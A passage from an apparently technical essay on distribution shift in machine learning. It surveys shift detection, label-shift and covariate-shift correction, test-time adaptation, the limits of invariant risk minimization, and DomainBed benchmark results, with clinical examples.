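A monitor that compared new predictions with old ones would raise an alarm almost immediately in the second row, where the model works as well as before. In the third row, the model is useless, but its predictions look much the same as before. With normally distributed data, a standard test of variances would need nearly 4,000 cases from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparing the two inputs jointly would work better, because X1 and X2 are no longer correlated.

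### Noticing that the population has changed

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of records could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It needs no labels, so a hospital can run one as soon as new patients arrive. For complex inputs such as images, comparing the raw data works badly, because these tests lose power as the number of variables grows. A common solution is to compare the classifier's outputs instead:

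1. Take some source records that the classifier was not trained on and a batch of recent records.
2. Run the classifier on both sets and keep the probability it gives to each class.
3. For each class, work out what share of each set falls at or below every possible probability, and find the largest gap between the two sets. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Convert each gap into a p-value, and report a shift if any p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, the cutoff is 0.005.

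The division in step 4 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, even though the procedure runs several tests at once.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a theoretical reason for looking at a classifier's outputs. It proves that under label shift, where only the mix of classes changes, the mix of predicted classes changes if and only if the true mix does. The proof requires that the training data contain every class and that the classifier can tell the classes apart to some extent. There is no such guarantee for other kinds of shift.

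Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested how well the idea works more generally in *Failing Loudly*, which became an early reference point for the field. They altered the test data from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For example, they added noise, rotated, moved and enlarged the pictures, removed many examples of one class, or made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all) and the number of images available to the test.

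The study compared several ways of summarising the images before testing. One was a domain classifier, a second model trained to tell source records from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on records it hasn't seen, the two sets must differ. The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts detected.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
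|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's outputs | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

Detecting shift from the classifier's outputs worked best overall, and a deployed classifier produces these outputs anyway. Rabanser and colleagues had not expected the method to work so well on shifts for which the theory gives no guarantee. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and even with 10,000 images it missed nearly half of the small ones. It also performed poorly when a shift affected only a tenth of the images.

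Many shifts that such tests detect are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their method correctly found a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. It even found a shift between the standard training and test portions of MNIST, apparently because the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training portion.

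They therefore suggest a second step. The domain classifier picks out the new records that look least like the old ones, and a person labels a few of these to check whether the model gets them right. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy on the new data with labels for between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the images. The estimate is biased, though, because the person checks only the most unusual records.

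Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weekly results are independent.

### Flagging a single unfamiliar input

A two-sample test checks for shift across a whole batch of inputs, which doesn't help a doctor who has to decide about one patient. For individual cases, a developer can score each input by how unfamiliar it is and have the model abstain when the score is too high, so that a person decides.

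The simplest score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most likely class. If a classifier's confidence is 0.97 for one X-ray and 0.41 for another, it makes sense to send the second to a radiologist. The developer sets the cutoff on held-out source data, for example at the confidence level that 95% of cases exceed. About one in 20 ordinary cases then goes to a person, so the safeguard adds work even when the data haven't shifted. But a model can be very confident about an input unlike anything it was trained on.

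Distance-based scores address this by measuring how far a new case's learned features are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set or from the centre of each class. The distance usually takes account of how the features vary together. In the two-feature example, a case with X1 = 5 and X2 = −5 is strange because X2 normally rises with X1, although neither value is unusual by itself. By this measure, its squared distance from the centre of the data is 11.6, compared with 2.5 for a case where both values are 5. If the noise is normally distributed, a cutoff of 6.0 keeps 95% of training cases, so the model would abstain in the first case and answer in the second.

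Abstention works well for rare anomalies, such as a broken sensor or a kind of patient who never appeared in the training data. It is less useful when a relationship between variables stops holding for every case. If X2 becomes unrelated noise with its usual variance of 21, the same cutoff flags only about 20% of cases. The model would still answer the other 80%, although X2 is no longer informative for any of them.

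### Noticing that error has risen

The most direct approach is to find out what actually happened to some of the patients and count the model's mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that this is what should trigger an alarm, because users care about the model's performance and most shifts don't affect it much. They define a harmful shift as one that raises the error by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five percentage points. Their method then has four steps:

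1. Measure the error on held-out source data and calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true source error probably doesn't exceed.
2. As outcomes arrive in use, keep a running average of the error.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower confidence bound on this average.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single look at the data. The bound in step 3 is wider so that it holds at every moment simultaneously. If the true running average never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including gradual ones. It requires independent outcomes and a measure of error that has a maximum, but the model doesn't have to be well calibrated.

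The price of so few assumptions is a slow alarm. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of 1,000 held-out cases and the tolerance is five points. With a simple bound, at a confidence level of 97.5%, the source error could be as high as 14.3%. No alarm can then go off until the lower bound on the new error exceeds 19.3%, even though the hospital wanted to know about anything above 15%. (Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds for this reason.)

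The running average adds to the delay. If the model's error is 10% for the first 1,000 cases in use and then jumps to 30%, it takes another 333 cases for the average to reach 15%, before allowing for any statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. But the hospital then no longer has the same bound on the total number of false alarms, and can limit only how often they occur.

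Labels may also be scarce. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplement a few true labels with many produced by a second model. They first estimate the deployed model's error by treating the second model's labels as correct, then use the cases with true labels to measure this estimate's bias and subtract it. A poor second model makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

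They tested this with one true label and 15 machine-made ones at each time step. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the true error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. With a small language model answering questions that became harder, the error passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about 530. These delays are long given that Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen them.

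### Correcting for a changed mix of inputs

Once a hospital knows something has changed, it has to repair the model or stop using it. Each method of repair assumes that some part of the old system has stayed the same, so advocates of detection also rely on invariance, but they can choose the assumption after seeing some of the new data.

Importance weighting is for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. The developer retrains the model on the old labelled records, but multiplies the loss on each record by

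w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p is the distribution of inputs in the source and q the distribution in the target. If 20% of the training patients are over 70 but half of the new patients are, each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The average weighted loss on the old records then equals the average loss on the new patients, provided that a seventy-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before. No labels from the new patients are necessary.

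The source must also contain enough of every kind of patient in the target. If only 1% of the training patients are over 70, each of them gets a weight of 50, and a few unusual individuals can dominate the training. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted data are then about as informative as 4% as many unweighted records. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the usual guarantees become uninformative if the weights have no upper limit, which happens when some of the new inputs never occurred in the source.

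Importance weighting doesn't help if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, because the old records reflect the old relation no matter how they are weighted.

### Correcting for a changed mix of outcomes

Lipton and colleagues developed a correction for label shift. They give the example of a pneumonia model trained in August on a year's X-rays and used during an outbreak in January. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray but has become more common, so the model underestimates the risk whenever it is uncertain.

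The method uses the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for each true class. In an invented example, 10% of the source patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. The matrix below gives each entry as a share of all source patients.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
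| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In January, the classifier flags 24% of patients, and nobody knows yet which of them have pneumonia. Let w₁ be the new prevalence of pneumonia divided by the old one, and w₀ the same ratio for patients without it. If the disease looks the same as before, the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates, so

0.08w₁ + 0.09w₀ = 0.24 and 0.02w₁ + 0.81w₀ = 0.76.

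The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 0.89, so the prevalence has doubled to 20%. The share of flagged patients rose much less, from 17% to 24%, because many flags were false alarms both before and after the shift.

The developer can retrain on the old records with these weights or adjust the model's outputs by Bayes' rule. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 2/0.89 = 2.25 gives odds of 0.56, or a risk of 0.36.

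With more than two classes, the calculation is the same but requires inverting a larger matrix. The inverse doesn't exist if the classifier can't distinguish some of the classes, and the estimates are very noisy if it barely can. In that case, Lipton and colleagues leave the weights at 1. They also suggest correcting the model only after a test has found a shift, since a correction based on chance fluctuations can make a good model worse.

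The assumption that each class looks the same is a causal one. Lipton and colleagues associate it with problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with problems where the inputs cause the label. In the Michigan case, a label-shift correction would have treated the extra alerts as evidence that sepsis had become more common, and raised every patient's estimated risk. But if the letter's explanation is right, a fever had become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis, and the model should have responded less strongly to it.

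Lipton and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no new labels. If only the mix of classes has changed, reweighting the old inputs with the estimated weights should give them the same distribution as the new inputs. A clear mismatch shows that something else has changed too.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled data it receives in use. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) designed an influential version, *Tent*, for neural networks that are already in service and whose training data may no longer be available. Tent adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident.

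Tent measures confidence by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the predicted probability of each class. For two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99/1 prediction has 0.06. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct.

Many networks contain layers that standardise their internal signals, by subtracting each signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then multiply the result by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent changes only these layers. For each batch of new inputs, it does the following:

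1. It replaces the means and standard deviations from training with those of the current batch.
2. It makes its predictions and calculates their average entropy.
3. It moves the scales and shifts a small step in the direction that lowers this entropy, and uses the new values for the next batch.

Changing only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, reduces the risk that the network will drift far from what it learned in training. Using a whole batch matters too, because the easiest way to lower the entropy of a single prediction is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely.

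On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. Recalculating the means and standard deviations reduced it to 17.3%, and the full method, which also makes the network's predictions more confident, reduced it to 14.3%. On a version with 100 classes, the error rate fell from 67.2% to 42.6% and then to 37.3%. In both cases, most of the improvement came from the recalculation.

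For Tent to work, the network's confident predictions must still tend to be correct in the new environment. This is plausible for a blurred photograph, where the classes remain distinct but the network's internal signals have shifted. It is less plausible when the network already confuses the classes, and training it to be more confident then reinforces its mistakes. Wang and colleagues found such a case with a network trained on handwritten digits and used on photographs of house numbers, where Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

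Many later methods try to make this safer. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), one of them, EATA, was prompted by the finding that adapting to the most uncertain inputs can do harm. Others use pseudo-labels, which means training the model on its own predictions as if they were correct.

### Retraining on new outcomes

If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed in an unknown way, the remaining option is to collect new labelled cases and retrain the model. This requires no assumption about what the old and new environments have in common, but the new environment must last long enough for the retrained model to be useful.

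Retraining isn't always necessary. In the hospital data that Nestor and colleagues studied, accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital changed its record-keeping software, which stored the same measurements in a different form. Finlayson and colleagues note in the supplement to their letter that changing how the data entered the model was enough to fix this. In the letter itself, they recommend recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, retraining it when treatments change, and sometimes switching it off after an unexpected event.

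Choosing how far back the new training data should go is difficult. Recent records reflect the new environment, but there are few of them at first. In the two-feature example, suppose X2 has become noise of variance 1. Retraining on plenty of new records removes X2 from the model and lowers the error from 19.1 to 10. Retraining on an equal mix of old and new records only reduces the weight on X2, which leaves an error of 11.2.

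The same numbers support waiting to correct the model until the link breaks. A developer who drops X2 from the start has an error of 10 throughout. One who keeps X2 and retrains after the break has an error of 0.91 before the break, 19.09 until the retrained model is ready, and 10 afterwards. Keeping X2 therefore lowers the error by 9.09 each week before the break and raises it by the same amount each week until the retrained model is ready. If the number of patients is steady, keeping X2 gives a lower average error whenever the link lasts longer than the retraining takes.

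Fast repair matters more when the break is worse. If X2 turns into noise of variance 21, the error before the repair is 35.6, and each week of delay cancels nearly three weeks of earlier gains. The delay includes the time to notice the problem, observe enough new outcomes and test the new model. Outcomes arrive quickly for a model that predicts sepsis within six hours, but most would arrive too late to be useful for a model that predicts death within five years.

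## Can training data reveal which features are stable?

When outcomes take years to observe, a hospital can't count on correcting a model in time, which strengthens the case for prevention. But without a causal diagram, prevention depends on inferring that a relationship that is the same in every training environment will also be the same in new ones. This inference can be wrong even with unlimited data from each training environment.

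### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which each case arises as follows:

1. The label y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
2. The invariant features have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c. Both μ_c and the variance are the same in every environment.
3. The environmental features, of which there are d_e, have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e. Both μ_e and the variance depend on the environment e.
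4. The developer observes a mixture of all the features that loses no information about them.

If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor, barring coincidences, when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, the predictor that minimises IRM's objective relies on environmental features.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Half of all patients have a disease, and each of three features has variance 1. The stable feature S averages 1 in sick patients everywhere. In sick patients, the unstable features U1 and U2 average 2 and 1 at hospital A, but 1 and 2 at hospital B. Healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign.

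The sum U1 + U2 has the same relation to the disease at both hospitals, although neither variable does on its own. In sick patients, the sum averages 3 at both A and B, with the same variance, so a given value implies the same probability of disease at either hospital. The sum therefore meets IRM's condition exactly. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers, including at a new hospital where U1 averages −2 and U2 averages −1 in sick patients.

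| Features used | Hospitals A and B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| S | 84% | 84% |
| U1 + U2 | 98% | 2% |
| S and U1 + U2 | 99% | 7% |

IRM chooses the most accurate predictor that meets its condition, which here is the one in the last row.

A third training hospital where U1 and U2 average 3 and 1 would solve the problem. Their sum would average 4 there instead of 3, and no other weighting of U1 and U2 would have the same relation to the disease at all three hospitals. In general, each environment after the first rules out one dimension of unstable combinations, so ruling out d_e dimensions takes d_e + 1 environments, provided each differs from the others in a new way. A hospital where U1 and U2 both average 1.5 wouldn't help, because their sum would still average 3.

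Two environments were enough for the earlier two-feature example and for Colored MNIST because each had only one unstable feature. Photographs and medical records probably have many more, and nobody knows how many. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect unstable features to far outnumber the environments in complex data.

Their threshold is still much lower than the number Arjovsky and colleagues had shown to be sufficient. If 1,000 input variables mix five stable and five unstable features, the older formula gives 1,196 environments and the new one gives six. But the new threshold is also a minimum, so IRM would fail with five environments.

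### Cases unlike the training data

With a non-linear mixture, each extra environment no longer rules out a dimension of unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that switches between two rules. They draw a ball around the centre of each class in each training environment, in the space of environmental features. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and, like an ordinarily trained predictor, uses every feature outside them.

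Almost all training cases lie inside the balls if there are many environmental features. With 100 features of variance 1, a case typically lies about 10 units from the centre of its ball. If the balls have a radius of 14.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula implies that fewer than four training cases in a million lie outside. A developer with 100,000 records would probably have no cases outside the balls, and so could not use IRM's penalty to distinguish this predictor from a truly invariant one.

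Suppose the centres in a new environment are 20 units from every training centre. The new cases are then typically about 22 units from the training centres, so nearly all of them lie outside the balls, where the predictor relies on unstable features. If the link between those features and the label reverses strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

IRM can fail because its objective constrains a model only on inputs that occur in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar methods, which have the same limitation. They prove that a bad predictor with almost no penalty exists, but a real training run might not find it.

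Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in the non-linear case. They argue that ordinary training would work just as well if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones. Their conclusion seems too broad. Their argument against IRM depends on test data that look unlike the training data, but the test images in Colored MNIST have the same digits and colours as the training images, only in different proportions. IRM mostly succeeded there, while ordinary training failed. That success is weak evidence that IRM would work on a new scanner whose images look unlike anything in the training data.

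### Unstable predictors that escape the penalty

The penalty in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, tests only whether rescaling all of a model's outputs would lower its error in some environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that a predictor can pass this test without meeting IRM's full definition of invariance.

One example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 represents the digit's shape and equals Y, except that its sign flips with probability 0.1. X2 represents the digit's colour and equals Y, except that its sign flips with probability β, which is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Only two predictors meet the full definition of invariance: 0.8·X1 and the predictor that always outputs zero.

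To find the predictors with zero penalty, let a be the output when both bits are 1, and b the output when X1 is 1 and X2 is −1. Reversing both bits reverses the output. For squared error, the penalty is zero in an environment if

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so an equation that holds for two values of β holds for all of them. Matching the terms in β gives 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. The case a = b gives the two predictors that the full definition allows. The case a + b = 1.25 adds two more, with outputs of 0.96 and 0.29 in either order, and both use colour.

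The predictor with a = 0.96 and b = 0.29 has the lowest training error of the four, so IRMv1 selects it when the penalty is very strong. The table gives half the mean squared error.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM (0.8·X1) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

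IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training in the test environment. It avoids the penalty because two errors cancel out. When both bits are 1, the predictor's output is 0.96, while the true average of Y is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When only X1 is 1, its output is 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The outputs are too far from 0 in some cases and too close to 0 in others, so rescaling them all by the same factor wouldn't help.

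Adding training environments wouldn't necessarily help either. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 would make the same choice no matter how many were added, as long as β was below 0.28 in each of them.

The damage in this example is limited to the model's confidence. All the predictors except "always predict zero" give the same yes-or-no answers as X1, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these flip rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, whereas it did clearly better on the original Colored MNIST.

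Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because exact conditions that hold for the true distributions almost never hold for a finite sample. With shape flipping at a rate of 0.25 and colour at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, IRM finds the right predictor. When they changed these rates by at most 0.005 to imitate the effect of sampling, only the predictor that always outputs zero still met the exact conditions. A moderate penalty tolerates such noise, but its strength is hard to choose without target data.

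Even when a method finds a real invariance in the training environments, it may not hold in others. Kamath and colleagues prove that an invariance across almost any two training environments will hold in the others if there are finitely many inputs and outcomes and every probability is an analytic function of the settings that distinguish the environments. An analytic function's behaviour over a small range determines it everywhere. The two-bit example meets these conditions. If the probabilities are merely continuous, a relationship can hold over a whole range of settings and fail outside it. There is no obvious reason to expect a hospital's policies to follow an analytic function.

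### Stronger penalties, richer features and more environments

In the two-bit example, strengthening the penalty makes the problem worse, because IRMv1 then relies more on colour. Kamath and colleagues consider a stricter definition of invariance, which requires the joint distribution of the prediction and the outcome to be the same in every environment. No useful predictor can meet this requirement if the outcome is more common in some environments than in others, as most diseases are.

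Another reply is to start with richer features from a large network trained on other data. These may already separate an animal from its background well enough for a linear model to finish the task. The linear theory would then apply, and the developer would need only more environments than unstable dimensions. But the fitted model can still use the background, so the developer still has to find out which features are unstable.

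Collecting more environments helps in principle. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) prove a guarantee without causal assumptions in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They assume that environments are drawn at random from some population and that some rule has a tolerable error, such as 30% or less, in all of them. Their method minimises the highest error across the training environments. With enough of these environments, the resulting model's error stays within a slightly higher limit in all but a small share of new environments, and that share is chosen in advance.

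For a given share, the number of environments needed grows at most in proportion to d·log(1/α), ignoring other logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility, and α is the gap between the two error limits. The number can be much smaller if the environments are alike. The guarantee suits a developer who samples 50 hospitals at random and sells to others in the same country. It doesn't cover a policy that every hospital adopts next year, because next year's hospitals are not random draws from this year's population.

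Adding environments also has a drawback for methods that require invariance across all of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that the set of features that meet this requirement can only shrink as environments are added, and that a model may lose information that is reliable in most environments. *Beyond Invariance* (2026) therefore measures how much each factor shifts and how much it affects the prediction before deciding whether to suppress it.

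Variety among training environments matters more than their number, and a developer can sometimes add it. For example, a hospital could draw blood at random hours for a month to create an environment where the hour of a test is unrelated to how worried the doctor was.

### Causal knowledge in place of environments

Many datasets don't record which environment each case came from. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that clinical datasets often lack reliable information about this. A developer may still know that certain differences between cases shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a different background behind the same bird or a different microscope used on the same tissue.

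Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use pairs of such cases in place of environments:

1. Run both members of each pair through a fixed, pretrained network and subtract one set of features from the other.
2. Find the directions in which these differences vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the features of all the training cases.
4. Fit a model to what remains, using ordinary training or any other method.

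The pairs must cover every kind of irrelevant variation that could mislead the model. Pairs that differ only in background, however many there are, don't help identify misleading objects in the foreground. The members of each pair must also differ only in irrelevant ways, or step 3 may remove useful information.

Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a new environment, assuming that the relation between the stable features and the label never changes. Part of the bound comes from errors in estimating the unstable directions. Once there are more pairs than features, this part shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. It also grows with the noise in the pairs relative to the strength of the weakest unstable direction they reveal.

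On versions of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, removing the directions improved average accuracy in new environments for all eight training methods tested. It also beat a simpler penalty on differences between paired predictions in 15 of 16 comparisons. On UrbanCars, using pairs for both misleading cues worked better than using pairs for only one. The method can protect only against variation that someone anticipated and included in the pairs.

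Knowing the source of a misleading link can also be enough. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) considers data from several sources, such as hospitals, where some sources have a higher proportion of positive cases than others. A model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. If changing the source would never change the model's prediction for a case, the model's error stays the same however the positive cases are spread among the sources, provided that the overall proportion of positive cases doesn't change. Nobody can identify this kind of shift from data that don't include the source or a proxy for it.

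### How much data it takes

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when finite data are enough to separate stable from unstable features. They measure the diversity of the environments by a number γ, which is larger when the unstable features behave more differently from one environment to another. In a linear model with normally distributed data, where the environments differ only in how the label affects the unstable features, γ = 0 makes the stable features impossible to identify with any amount of data. Otherwise, the number of records needed from each environment is proportional to

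k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where k of the d dimensions are stable and E is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. The formula holds only if the environments between them expose every unstable direction. That takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which is the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

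One simulation used four environments and 20 features, four of them stable in the standard setting. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Four environments could be enough, even though the general theory requires 17, because each simulated input was either stable or unstable, so a method could judge the inputs separately. Inputs that mix stable and unstable features, such as pixels, can't be judged this way.

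Computation can be an obstacle even when the data are sufficient. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many records as trying every subset of features. They also construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a manageable number of records but no fast algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. Without this assumption, Gu and colleagues prove that finding invariant sets is NP-hard, even when the data determine the stable features uniquely. Both hardness results concern the hardest cases, so typical datasets may be easier.

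Zhou and colleagues also trained models on Colored MNIST with moderately diverse environments. The table gives percentage accuracies in the test environment.

| Training images | Greyscale images | IRM | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| 2,000 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 |

With more data, IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank from three points to one, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Both methods also came much closer to the greyscale model. This must be an easier task than the original Colored MNIST, where label noise limited even a perfect digit classifier to 75% accuracy.

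More data doesn't always make the choice of method less important. In a separate comparison, IRM's lead on the group of images where each model did worst grew from two points with 1,000 training images to eight with 5,000.

They also found that IRM reached 61% on the worst group, compared with 54% for ordinary training, when colour was equally misleading in all the training environments. The environments contained no information about which feature was unstable, so the gain must have come from something other than invariance, perhaps a general restraining effect of the penalty. Some of IRM's advantage in other experiments may have the same source.

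Two papers by Zheng offer guarantees for small samples, but neither proof holds. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, argues that a strong enough penalty on a model's complexity guarantees good performance in new environments, apart from a term for the distance between source and target that training can't reduce. The argument depends on a theorem about how far a model's measured error can exceed its true error, but the theorem has a simple counterexample. Suppose a fixed model sees one record from each of 100 environments and is right or wrong on each with equal probability. Replacing one environment changes the average error by at most 0.01. The theorem then implies that the measured error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true error by more than 0.0012. The actual chance of exceeding it by at least 0.01 is 46%.

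Zheng (2026) claims in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* that the number of records needed from each environment falls as the number of environments rises, down to a fixed minimum. The main bound implies that, with enough data, a single model can do as well on average as a separate best model for each environment, which is impossible if the same input has opposite labels in different environments.

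### Agreement under intervention

Comparing environments shows only how features and outcomes vary together under the conditions that occurred. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, distinguish this from agreement under intervention, which concerns what happens when someone sets a feature directly. A feature can look the same in every environment because all the images were processed the same way, even if it has nothing to do with what the images show.

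Cheng and Li propose testing the parts of a model's internal representation by replacing them. To test whether a part is necessary, they swap in the same part from another image and check whether the model still gives the right answer. To test whether it is sufficient, they keep that part and replace all the others. Each part must represent the same thing in every environment. Otherwise "part three" might represent shape in photographs and colour in sketches, and its score in one would not predict its score in the other.

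These tests intervene on the model, so they show which features it uses, but not whether those features will stay predictive in new data. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, replacing the grass will make its answers worse, and the grass will look necessary even if cows in later images often stand elsewhere.

An intervention in the world can also mislead if it changes the wrong thing. Relieving a patient's chest pain doesn't cure lung cancer, but pain is still good evidence of it. A more useful experiment changes the process that produces a feature, for example by drawing blood at random hours, and checks whether the feature still predicts the outcome.

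### What a developer can check

Before using an invariance method, a developer can check whether the environments differ enough to be informative. Zhou and colleagues suggest first training an ordinary model, measuring how each of its learned features correlates with the outcome in each environment, and taking the median difference between environments. In their experiments, the median was 0.12 for Colored MNIST with uninformative environments and 0.45 with diverse ones. If the median is low, they recommend looking for more varied environments before collecting more records.

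However, comparing correlations across sources can identify the wrong feature as stable. In the variant of the two-feature example where only the variance of X1 differs between sources, the correlation of the causal feature X1 with Y rises from 0.71 to 0.82, while that of the anti-causal feature X2 barely changes, from 0.976 to 0.984. Regression weights are a better guide here because, when Y is regressed on each feature alone, only the weight on X2 changes.

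After training, the developer can group cases by the model's prediction and compare their actual outcomes across environments. This would expose the unstable predictor in the two-bit example, because cases with a prediction of 0.29 have an average outcome of 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 3,400 records from each environment.

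Another common check is to hold out one environment at a time. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend it for choosing how strongly to restrain an ordinary model. It can reveal an unstable link only if that link breaks in the held-out environment. In the example with three hospitals, a model trained at A and B using S and U1 + U2 would be 99.9% accurate at the third, where U1 and U2 average 3 and 1, but only 7% accurate at the hospital where those features reverse.

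An invariance claim may not hold for inputs unlike those in training, so the developer should also measure how far new cases are from the training data and be wary of predictions for distant ones. None of these checks will flag a link that is equally strong in every training environment if the new cases resemble the training data. The developer then has to ask the people who produce the data, such as the nurses who take the blood samples, what could change.

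## Do real shifts break the correlations that ordinary models use?

Dropping an unstable feature helps only if its link to the outcome breaks often enough, or badly enough, in use. Worked examples can't show how often that happens, so researchers have trained many thousands of models on public datasets and tested them in unfamiliar environments. Ordinary training has done very well in most of these tests, but critics reply that few of the datasets contain the kind of shift that would hurt its performance.

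### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for making models work in new environments, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions, in a test called DomainBed. The nine were ordinary training, IRM, a version of group DRO that treats each environment as a group, and six others, most of which try to make the learned features similar in every environment.

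DomainBed has seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, a set of rotated digits, and five sets of more realistic images. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

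They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. A developer can test them on held-out data from the training environments, on one whole training environment held out at a time, or on data from the target environment. The last option is unrealistic because the developer is supposed to have no target data, but it shows what a method could achieve with ideal tuning. The table gives average percentage accuracies in the hidden environments.

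| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven | Best method, all seven | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One held-out training environment at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Target data | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

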